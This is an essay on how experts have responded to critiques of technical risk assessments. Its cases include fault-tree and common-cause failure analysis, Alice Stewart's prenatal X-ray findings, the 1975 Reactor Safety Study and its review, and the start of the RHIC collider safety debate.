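# How expert communities receive and resist critiques of their technical risk assessments

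## What risk assessments claim and what counts as resisting a critique

A risk assessment is a technical estimate of what can go wrong with an activity, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. Engineers write them for reactors and spacecraft, toxicologists for chemicals, physicists for particle colliders and, more recently, AI developers for their models. Governments and companies rely on them when deciding whether to go ahead. A critique is a published, reasoned argument, from inside or outside the profession, that an assessment is wrong, incomplete or misdescribed. Experts sometimes correct their figures in response, sometimes show that the critic made a mistake and sometimes ignore the critique. Telling these responses apart requires knowing what the assessment claims.

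### The three questions

The standard definition comes from two American engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they proposed, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a list, each line of which is a "triplet" of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole list:

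R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to the certainty of one death. They preferred a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. They thought a single curve was not enough, since analysts rarely know how often each scenario would occur. A full assessment therefore contains a family of curves, which can show, for instance, that the analysts are 90% confident that accidents of a given size happen no more often than a given rate. So an assessment contains a claim about the world and a claim about how much the analysts know, and either can be wrong.

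### How analysts build a small probability

Most kinds of catastrophic accident have happened rarely or never, so analysts cannot estimate their frequency by counting past cases. Instead, they break the accident into more common events whose frequencies they can estimate from operating records, tests or expert judgement. Their usual tool is the fault tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* (1981) treats it as a deductive method in which the analyst starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it.

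Suppose a plant needs cooling water and has two pumps, either of which is enough. At the top of the tree stands "no cooling water". Beneath it the analyst draws an AND gate, because the outcome requires both pumps to fail. Beneath each pump goes an OR gate, because a dead motor or a stuck valve will stop it. For rare faults, the probabilities under an OR gate roughly add. Those under an AND gate combine by a rule that Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls essential to all such computations:

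p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, pump B is no more likely to fail when pump A has failed, and both fail together once in a million demands. But suppose 5% of failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flood in the pump room or a maintenance crew that misassembled both. These shared failures occur in 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 in a million, and independent coincidences add about 0.9 in a million. The plant is then about fifty times more likely to lose its cooling than the first calculation implied, although each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands. Adding a third pump would lower the independent estimate to one in a billion, but if the shared cause stops all three, the actual figure stays near 50 in a million.

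Engineers call these common-cause failures. *Common Cause Analysis*, a manual from the software vendor PTC, lists models for handling them, and the 5% is the "beta factor" in one of those models. In the tree, the shared event becomes an extra input to the OR gate beneath each pump. Engineers have plenty of records of single pumps failing but few of two failing together, so the beta factor tends to rest on less data and more judgement than anything else in the calculation.

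### What a critic can attack

A critic of the pump estimate might find an error in the calculation, such as failures per year entered as failures per demand. Recomputing settles this. An omitted scenario is harder to deal with. If the analysts left the flood off the tree, every number on it can be correct and the total still far too low. A critic may also accept the tree and the best estimate but object that the analysts understated their uncertainty. If the shared fraction could lie anywhere between 1% and 20%, the chance of losing both pumps lies between about 11 and 200 in a million, and reporting only "51 in a million" omits that range. A review panel made this criticism of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear plants, according to a short history in the magazine Resources.

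The remaining target is an unstated value judgement. Data alone cannot settle whether an assessment should count only deaths in the first weeks or also cancers thirty years later, or how strong the evidence for a danger must be before an analyst accepts it. Philosophers call the second problem inductive risk. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends a value-neutral ideal in which assessors estimate risks and decision-makers weigh them, but still takes for granted that values shape which risks to prioritise and how to evaluate their consequences.

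These targets are worth keeping apart because experts can easily answer a different critique from the one they received. If a critic points out that an assessment left out a flood, rechecking the arithmetic does not address the criticism.

Kaplan and Garrick's response to critics of the Reactor Safety Study is an example of a direct reply. The critics had argued that there are infinitely many possible accidents and an analysis can list only some of them, so careful work on those gives no comfort about the rest. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this limit of risk analysis but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They argued that any alternative would also need a risk analysis with the same gap, so the gap doesn't count against reactors in particular. They then added a single category to the list for all the scenarios nobody had thought of. They proposed to estimate its frequency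 with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using the fact that no such accident had happened yet.

This is a serious answer, but weaker than it looks. All the options have a gap, but the gaps may differ in size, and a new technology presumably has more surprises left than an old one. A clean record also puts only a loose limit on the rate of unlisted accidents. After 1,000 reactor-years without one, a true rate of one per 100 reactor-years can almost be ruled out, since it would produce such a record only about once in 22,000 times. But rates of one per 10,000 and one per 10 million both fit the record well, since they would produce it about 90% and 99.99% of the time. The choice between those two rates depends mostly on the analyst's prior belief.

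### A test for resistance

Kaplan and Garrick's reply was a partial concession. Experts can also correct the assessment, rebut the critique by showing errors in its reasoning or its use of the data, or stay silent. They, or the institutions around them, can also penalise the critic by withholding money, posts or access. A penalty can accompany any of the other responses. For example, a profession may correct its figures and still punish the person who forced the correction.

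*Resistance* means failing to answer a critique on its merits, or continuing as before after conceding its main point. *Justified rejection* means setting a critique aside for reasons that address its argument and hold up when checked. Neither definition depends on who turned out to be right, so experts who dismiss a critique by questioning the critic's qualifications have resisted it even if the critique was mistaken. Justified rejection can become resistance if experts keep repeating a reason after it has failed a later test.

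This definition counts silence as resistance, which may seem harsh on people with limited time. Whether the silence is unreasonable is a separate question that depends on the stakes.

Take the pumps again. A letter reaches the engineers, claiming that 5% of failures hit both pumps where the assessment assumed independence. They give the letter a 1% chance of being right, and a proper check would cost $10,000. The plant will call on its pumps 1,000 times over its life, so if the letter is right the lifetime chance of losing both is about 5%, where the assessment implied 0.1%. In a bottling factory, where lost cooling spoils $100,000 of stock, the error would cost about $4,900 on average if it exists. Multiplied by the 1% chance that it does exist, that comes to $49, and the engineers can sensibly throw the letter away. Where lost cooling means a $10 billion accident, the same arithmetic gives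 about $4.9 million, nearly 500 times the price of the check. Engineers at that plant should look into the letter even if they give it one chance in 40,000. (The sums assume that a check would find the error and that the repair is cheap.)

If anything, the case for checking is stronger than the sums indicate, because an average weights every dollar of loss equally. Paté-Cornell points out that an average is not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes.

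Critics could exploit this by predicting so many deaths that the product is large even when their argument is poor. But the calculation only justifies spending a little on the cheapest test that could refute the claim, and spending more only if the claim passes. The engineers don't have to believe the letter or shut the plant.

### Alice Stewart and prenatal X-rays

In the 1950s British doctors regularly X-rayed pregnant women to see how the fetus lay, and most people assumed that low doses of radiation were safe. Alice Stewart, a physician who ran the social medicine unit at Oxford, wanted to know what was causing childhood leukaemia. The disease was so rare that following healthy children until some fell ill would have required an enormous study, so she ran a case-control study instead. Her team traced children who had died of cancer, matched each with a living child of the same sex and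 age from the same area, and sent local medical staff to interview both mothers.

She published a preliminary result from 547 pairs in 1956 and the main paper in 1958. *Childhood cancer research in Oxford I* (Bithell, Draper and colleagues, 2018) gives the main paper's figures. Among 1,299 pairs, 178 mothers of the dead children had had an abdominal X-ray during the pregnancy, compared with 93 mothers of the living children. The odds of an X-ray were about twice as high for the mothers of the dead children.

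Other epidemiologists objected that a mother who has lost a child may search her memory of the pregnancy harder than other mothers do. If so, an association between prenatal X-rays and childhood cancer would appear even if the X-rays did no harm. This "recall bias" objection challenged Stewart's central argument, and her team did not dispel it by checking the mothers' accounts against hospital records. The Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical research, commissioned a test. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Alice Stewart and link between foetal x rays and childhood cancer* (2018), Richard Doll and two other epidemiologists studied 39,000 children and found no link between prenatal X-rays and cancer.

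So far the experts had behaved well, giving a reason that addressed the argument and then checking it. But their test was weaker than its size suggests, because those 39,000 children produced far fewer cases of leukaemia than Stewart had collected, and a study with few cases can miss a real effect. In 1962 Brian MacMahon published a study of 734,243 children born in American maternity hospitals. He took the X-ray histories from medical records, so they didn't depend on mothers' memories, and found cancer mortality around 40% higher in the exposed children. *Pre-natal irradiation and childhood malignancy* (Bithell and Stewart, 1975) covered 8,513 pairs and reported a relative risk of 1.47, which rose in proportion to the number of films.

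Acceptance still came slowly. Kneale and Stewart (1980) published another analysis of memory bias in *Pre-conception X-rays and childhood cancers*. Doll, who had publicly disputed the finding with Stewart, eventually came to regard it as probably causal, and by the 1980s doctors rarely X-rayed a fetus. *Review of the risk of cancer following low and moderate doses*, a later survey of 60 studies, concludes that the evidence supports an excess risk from medical X-rays before birth at a low dose of about 0.02 gray.

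After 1962, anyone who rejected the association on grounds of recall bias alone was resisting the critique. Doubt on other grounds remained respectable for longer, because Stewart's risk estimates fitted poorly with those extrapolated from the survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, although most of that evidence concerned exposure after birth and at higher doses. Bithell and colleagues also suspect a reluctance to accept any danger in a widely used and valuable diagnostic tool. That can only be part of the explanation, because some clinicians were already trying to cut fetal doses for a different reason. *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain* recounts that in 1956 a well-known radiologist wanted hospitals to ban one pelvic view outright because of the dose to the fetus's gonads.

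It is hard to establish whether Stewart's colleagues penalised her. Her unit never won another Medical Research Council grant, but the Council's leukaemia committee had turned her down before she had any results, and Oxford had downgraded her department when she took it over in 1950. She left Oxford after reaching retirement age in 1974. Bithell and colleagues attribute her departure to the quarrel with Doll, by then a senior professor there, and to her "pugnacious defence" of her findings.

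### Ernest Sternglass and fallout

Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in the radiology department at the University of Pittsburgh, started from Stewart's work and went much further. In 1969 he argued that fallout from nuclear tests had interrupted the long decline in American infant mortality. Writers usually put the claimed toll at 400,000 infant deaths, but The Nation's *Remembering Ernest Sternglass* gives the figure in his September 1969 *Esquire* article as roughly 375,000. Both figures count "excess" deaths, so they depend on how fast mortality would have fallen without the tests.

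E. van der Smissen, a physician at the U.S. Public Health Service, reviewed Sternglass's argument in a July 1969 memo. Sternglass had reported a dramatic rise in leukaemia around Troy and Albany, New York, after rain brought down fallout there in 1953. His figures were four cases in 1946 and nine in 1965, but he had not allowed for population growth. As rates per 100,000 people, they showed no significant increase, and several of the 1965 patients had no connection with the area in 1953. Sternglass had also claimed that infant mortality rose by 40 to 50% in a band of states from Texas to North Carolina within five years of Trinity, the first atomic test, held in New Mexico in 1945. Van der Smissen thought it practically impossible for fallout on that scale to have reached those states, and named other possible causes of infant deaths and low birth weight, including smoking and malnutrition.

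Van der Smissen also admitted that nobody had definite proof that fallout had *not* raised mortality, and called for an intensive effort to confirm or refute the claim. The proposed first step was a pilot study of birth and death records in Nevada and Utah, requiring no more than one person-year of work. The expected-cost calculation supports much the same approach when a claim is unlikely but the harm it alleges is very large. The Service had planned something similar before but found no money for it.

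Stewart herself repudiated Sternglass. She had found that an X-ray doubled a child's chance of dying of cancer, a rare cause of death, and he had taken her to mean that it doubled infant mortality as a whole. Sternglass (1970) then blamed sharp increases in infant mortality on gases from nuclear reactors in normal operation. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Critique of "Infant Mortality and Nuclear Power Generation"* found his conclusions about doses and deaths invalid. The Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, so its judgment alone would not carry much weight, but the Public Health Service had reached the same general conclusions.

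Sternglass's critics were justified in rejecting his leukaemia claim, since the effect vanished when they reanalysed his own numbers. On infant mortality, van der Smissen had good objections but no finished reanalysis, only a proposal for a county-by-county check of Texas. For the Trinity test, the memo relied on a Los Alamos publication that reported no fallout problem, and later evidence has weakened that support. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) published an article on evidence of unusually high infant mortality in the counties downwind, which New Mexico's health department had collected and which was ignored for some 70 years. Ortmeyer and Makhijani (1997), in *Let Them Drink Milk*, also report a National Cancer Institute finding that the Nevada tests exposed American children to 15 to 70 times as much radiation as Congress had previously been told. Neither finding vindicates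 Sternglass's figure, because the first concerns a few counties and the second concerns doses to the thyroid. But they show that experts can be right to reject a critic's number even when their own is also wrong.

### Which critics become famous

Stewart has a biographer and a place in the history of medicine largely because she was right. Most critics who were wrong have neither, though Sternglass is remembered because his claim was so large. This distorts any attempt to learn from well-known cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 critiques are correct, and half of the correct ones become famous but only 1% of the mistaken ones do. The famous cases would then include ten correct critiques and about ten mistaken ones. A reader of those cases would conclude that critics are right half the time, when the true rate is 2%.

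A second distortion makes experts look more stubborn than they are. Critiques that are accepted quickly, as when an engineer points out a missing flood scenario and a colleague adds it to the assessment the next morning, rarely get written about. Disasters also lead investigators to search the files for earlier warnings, while warnings about accidents that never happened go unexamined. Famous cases can therefore show how resistance works, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. To estimate that, a researcher would have to choose critiques without knowing how they ended, for instance by following up every comment that outsiders submitted on a given assessment.

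## Understated uncertainty in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study was the first full-scale attempt to use fault trees to compute the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear power plant. Engineers also call it WASH-1400, after its document number, or the Rasmussen report, after its director Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Critics objected that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In 1978 an official review group agreed, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then withdrew its support for the main risk estimates but told its staff to keep using the method.

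### Why the government wanted a probability

By 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, badly needed a reassuring estimate of accident risk. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), traces this need to a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised the figure to perhaps 45,000 because reactors had grown larger, and the AEC did not publish it. Officials believed that such accidents were extremely improbable but could not show it. One contractor, working from sparse operating data, could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second attempt, which combined judgement with failure data, produced odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the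 estimates useless.

The people behind the new study wanted different things from it. The AEC's general manager hoped it would "bury" the 1957 report. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and other everyday dangers. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool for settling technical disputes in regulation. Stephen Hanauer and Rasmussen, who first planned the work, had doubts. Hanauer, the adviser who interviewed Rasmussen for the job, wondered whether they should dare to try before they knew how, and Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision.

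### What the study computed and what the public read

Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees supplied the probabilities at the branches. The team then used weather records and census data to estimate the deaths, injuries and damage that possible radioactive releases would cause. About 60 people worked on the project, which took three years and cost about $4 million. They analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type, and extended the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

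The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and liquefies, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. This was much higher than specialists had expected, so the calculation did not simply confirm what the AEC's leaders already believed. Specialists had usually put the chance of a meltdown at one in a million. In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen himself had given the commissioners that figure for a core melt with serious health effects. The team also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared causes, and little from the large failures that designers had planned for.

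Most readers, however, saw only the twelve-page executive summary. In one table, the summary gave an individual's yearly chance of dying as one in five billion for reactor accidents and one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It also estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, and that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many by striking an American population centre.

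The Reactor Safety Study's comparisons of reactor accidents with meteors and other disasters covered only deaths soon after the accident because, according to a footnote, no comparable long-term figures existed for the other disasters. But a later table in the summary gave 170 extra cancers a year after a one-in-a-million accident, most of them spread over a few decades, which implies several thousand cases that the meteor comparison left out. The study stated its uncertainty in notes under the charts, as a factor of five either way for the probabilities and four for the number of deaths. It admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but considered it unlikely that any omission would change the total significantly.

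The Reactor Safety Study stated that it made no judgement on whether the risk was acceptable, but the NRC's press release praised the study as "soundly based and impressive" and repeated the comparisons with everyday risks. In its later history of the episode, the NRC concedes that the team presented the probabilities with more confidence than the underlying data supported.

### Brookhaven's objection and the early reviews

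Brookhaven's staff objected to the whole idea of computing a probability. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, relying on a 1986 article by Arie Rip, reports that the laboratory had been the preferred contractor for the study, but its experts thought it "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from such meagre data. The AEC replaced it. (Downer describes an earlier Rasmussen report of 1967 on which WASH-1400 supposedly drew, but the study's own account shows that there was only one, which Rasmussen's team began in 1972.)

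Brookhaven's loss of the contract looks like a penalty for dissent, although a laboratory that thinks a calculation is impossible is also a poor choice to do it. Brookhaven's position was also weak because officials had to decide whether to license reactors and were already relying on a guess of one in a million. A rough calculation with visible steps could improve on that guess, provided its authors were honest about how rough it was.

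The AEC circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. Much of the criticism of the final version, published in October 1975, concerned how the team had handled those letters. A working group of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still reviewing the study in January 1977, according to its minutes (ACRS 1977). *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the government's use of the study as proof of safety. Congressman Morris Udall, chair of the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially over the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It deliberately mixed past critics of the study with past defenders and newcomers.

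### What the Lewis group found

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, did not uphold all of the main statistical criticisms of the study. Some critics had objected to its use of subjective probabilities, which are expert opinions expressed as numbers. The group thought these were unavoidable and sometimes very accurate, like racetrack odds, which closely match the results over many races. Others had complained that the study team forced nearly all its data into a skewed curve, the log-normal. The group agreed that some of the fits were bad, but expected the resulting errors to be at most a factor of two or three.

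It found another complaint entirely justified. Rasmussen's team had needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail together. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures also disable the others, the figure is one in a million. The team did not know where between these two values the truth lay, so it treated them as bounds and took the square root of their product:

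√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The data gave no reason to prefer one in a billion, and the ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind" and called the lower bound absurd.

The damage to the final estimate was smaller than this suggests. NRC staff had later estimated the same failure probability from operating experience. Based on one failure, a shutdown system found not to work during a test in Germany, in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation, they arrived at about 6 in 100,000 per demand, four or five times the study's estimate. But readers of the study could not have known that the error was so modest, because the square-root formula hid the enormous gap between the two bounds and the team did not carry that gap through to the end of the calculation.

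The reviewers found other judgements that were not obvious from the results. To estimate the death toll, the study team assumed that doctors across the country would give careful supportive treatment to everyone with a high dose. The reviewers thought this likely, but nobody had shown that it could happen or even planned properly for it. With only minimal treatment, about three times as many people would die. The team had also studied two reactors and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for differences between designs.

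Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands, a factor of five, were too narrow, but wrote that they could not say by how much and had no time to produce a better figure. Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures. Some of the study's faults had made reactors look too dangerous. The study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had helped during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. It also added 10% of each accident category's probability to the neighbouring categories, which raised the total risk. The reviewers called this "plain wrong" and suspected that critics would have protested loudly if it had lowered the risk.

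A wider error band can matter more than a change in the best estimate. With a best estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and an error factor of five, the true rate could be as high as one in 4,000, and 100 reactors would then have a core melt about every 40 years. If the right factor was 50, the best estimate would be the same, but the true rate could be as high as one in 400, and the same 100 reactors could have a core melt every four years. A government willing to build plants given the first range might reasonably hesitate given the second.

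The reviewers also found that some of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality" and stubbornly defended the control-rod calculation long after they should have abandoned it. The study team had ignored or evaded some cogent comments on the draft, and its report was so hard to follow that the reviewers struggled to trace any calculation from start to finish. The reviewers were impatient with many of the critics too. They complained that in reactor safety a "peer comment" could be anything that anybody wrote, with or without expertise or evidence of an error, so the good comments were lost among the rest. The poor quality of many comments partly explains the staff's behaviour, but it does not excuse their defence of the control-rod figure, which other experts had challenged on its merits.

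Despite these faults, Lewis and colleagues thought the study was a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. They considered the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely and more quickly. One member of the group, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to show that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

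### What the regulator withdrew

Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the commissioners' response on 18 January 1979. The commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said they no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. But they did not withdraw the whole study, and they supported wider use of such calculations, known as probabilistic risk assessment, wherever the data were good enough.

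Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff to send the Lewis report to every known recipient of the original study and to attach it to any copies of the study they distributed later. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

The title of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) went further than the commissioners had. Lewis was more careful on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, where he repeated his group's finding about the uncertainty and said he thought Rasmussen agreed with it. Four days after the NRC's statement, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked his colleagues, in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study* (1979), for a short public account of why the NRC licensed reactors at all. He thought they should have written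 one long before, and he expected it to rest on the safety record and on the NRC's reviews of design and construction.

The commissioners corrected the error on its merits and told the people it might have misled, which is the opposite of resistance by the test in the previous section. The staff's long defence of the control-rod figure was resistance, as was the team's silence on good comments. The same organisation therefore resisted criticism and accepted it within a few years, and it made the correction only after a congressman intervened.

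### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Critics could argue that the accident came sooner than the study's headline figure made likely. Suppose American power reactors had run for 400 reactor-years by then, which fits the Lewis group's "several hundred". At the headline rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one so soon was about 2%. It was about 10% at one in 4,000, the top of the study's stated range, and 33% at one in 1,000, which was outside that range. A single accident cannot settle the rate, but this one was evidence against the headline figure and fitted the Lewis group's finding that the range was too narrow.

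Defenders of the study could point out that the Three Mile Island accident involved a small leak and human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as major dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The containment building also held and little radiation escaped, which was consistent with the study's prediction that a typical core melt would kill nobody. Wellock credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation, and the NRC afterwards used the study's insights in regulation.

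Both sides had reasonable arguments because they were judging different outputs of the same calculation. The defenders' argument deserves somewhat less weight, since a warning about small leaks, human error and shared causes would cover many possible accidents, but the warning was still better guidance than regulators had been following.

### How the method outlived its numbers

The NRC's next large assessment, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. The NRC formed a special committee in 1989 to review it, because its quality would affect policy on severe accidents. The NRC also advised caution about any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the method might still leave things out. Since 1975, analysts had discovered failures that Rasmussen's team had barely recognised, such as damaged seals on coolant pumps, and new ways for operators to recover from an accident.

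In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC's commissioners called for more use of probabilistic assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the older engineering rules. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, a 1999 report from Congress's auditors at the GAO, still listed problems that the NRC had to solve before it could regulate this way. The NRC now says that probabilistic assessment plays a major role in its regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

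Defenders argue for keeping the method because it finds weaknesses even when its totals are unreliable. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. A problem with this valve was the largest contributor to the core-melt risk in one of the two reactors, and by 1978 the affected plants had already dealt with it. To fix it, engineers needed to know only that it was worse than the other faults. If every probability in an assessment is ten times too low, the total is badly wrong but the order of the faults stays the same.

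This argument works when errors affect all the faults roughly equally, but not when analysts underrate or omit one class of accident. The Lewis group, for instance, was not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes contributed very little to the risk. A plant owner who trusted that ranking might have fixed valves while ignoring electrical cables. A government deciding whether to build the plant also needs an estimate of the total risk, which rankings do not provide.

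Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that officials still treat the totals as facts. They cite a French manufacturer that told a British regulator to expect core damage in its new design once in 1.6 million reactor-years, and say catastrophic accidents have been far more frequent than official assessments predicted. Their criticism applies less strongly to Rasmussen's one in 20,000, which was 80 times more pessimistic than the manufacturer's figure. Newer designs may well be safer, but relying on a figure as small as one in 1.6 million without a large allowance for error would repeat the mistake the NRC conceded in 1979.

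### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

How large should such an allowance be? Lewis and colleagues wrote down the general rule for cases where several models might be right: multiply each model's answer by the probability that the model is correct, and add up the results. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, reduced this to two cases. Let X be the accident and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

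P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A published assessment normally supplies only P(X given A). Take an estimate of 5 in 100,000 a year, which is Rasmussen's figure, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the true rate is 1 in 100. The sum is

0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00015

or 15 in 100,000, about three times the original estimate. Two thirds of the risk now comes from the possibility that the analysts were wrong. The effect grows as the estimate shrinks. If they had reported one in a billion, the same 1% doubt would bring the total to about one in 10,000, and improving the calculation to one in a trillion would make no difference.

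The formula's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the other two numbers, the chance that the model is flawed and the accident rate if it is. A flawed argument does not make an accident likely, and some flaws exaggerate the danger. If the true rate under a flawed model were 1 in 1,000, the total would rise by only about a fifth. Suppose an analyst put the chance of a flawed model at 1% before looking at the operating record. If the rate under a flawed model were 1 in 100, 300 reactor-years would pass without a core melt only about 5% of the time. A clean record of that length should therefore cut the 1% to about 0.05%, which brings the total back to 5.5 in 100,000. With Three Mile Island included, one core melt in 400 reactor-years instead raises the original 1% to nearly 4%, and the total to about 41 in 100,000. The formula can't produce a trustworthy number by itself, but it shows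 which judgements the number depends on. It also makes it hard to defend setting the chance of a flawed model at zero, as an assessment does when it reports P(X given A) as the whole risk.

### Eleven teams and one ammonia plant

One way to measure model uncertainty is to give several teams the same problem. Between 1988 and 1990, eleven European countries each asked a team of their best experts to assess the risk of a small plant storing ammonia, a toxic gas. All the teams received the same description of the plant. According to the European Commission's report on the exercise, summarised in *Risky business* (Pfleeger, 2000), their risk estimates differed by a factor of 25,000. The teams had made different assumptions about which accidents to study, how the gas cloud would behave, and how quickly and effectively emergency crews would respond.

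Rasmussen's stated ranges, a factor of five either way on probability and four either way on deaths, together span a factor of 400. The eleven ammonia teams studied a far simpler plant, yet their answers spanned a factor of 25,000, more than sixty times as wide. The comparison is rough, because the 25,000 measures only the two most extreme answers and the others may have been much closer together. Part of the spread also came from teams answering slightly different questions. Still, if a client had hired just one of those teams, its error band would probably not have covered the other ten answers.

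In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) repeated the exercise with seven teams and another ammonia store. The teams again differed widely in how often they expected the same accidents to happen. But those that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, as the defenders of the Reactor Safety Study would have predicted. That agreement depended partly on their shared approach, since ranking the accidents without probabilities could lead to completely different conclusions.

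## Value judgements in the collider safety reports

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Two groups of physicists examined a suggestion that the collider might destroy the Earth, and both cleared it to run. Their most detailed critic objected that they had described the risk as safe when their own figures, even if correct, did not justify the word. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous. Whether a risk is small enough is a value judgement, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave such judgements to others.

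### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists have to make value judgements in order to do science. In his account, scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of some ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. He thought we would demand stronger evidence that the drug was safe. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

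Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Whoever has to act can then weigh these probabilities against how bad each kind of error would be. He pointed out that the same hypothesis may bear on several decisions, and that whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the decision. For example, the evidence that a vaccine is pure might be sufficient for giving it to monkeys but not to children.

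Rudner had anticipated this argument. A scientist who reports a probability of 2%, he said, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. Jeffrey could answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in 2000, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists make choices that could be mistaken long before they have a probability to report. In studies of dioxin, for example, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours could lead to needless regulation, and counting them as healthy could lead to more disease. The final figure that a decision-maker sees depends on those choices.

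*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) quotes a passage in which Douglas applies the same reasoning outside science. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. She argues that scientists should also consider the consequences of their errors.

### The killer strangelet

The scare over RHIC, Brookhaven's collider, began in early 1999, when an article about the machine in *Scientific American* led some readers to ask whether it could make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, tried to reassure them, replying in the magazine that it could not. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) recounts that he then volunteered that it might make "strangelets". He compared them to ice-9, a fictional form of ice that freezes every ocean it touches, though he thought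 a disaster implausible. Reporters took up the story, and Brookhaven's director appointed a panel of four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate.

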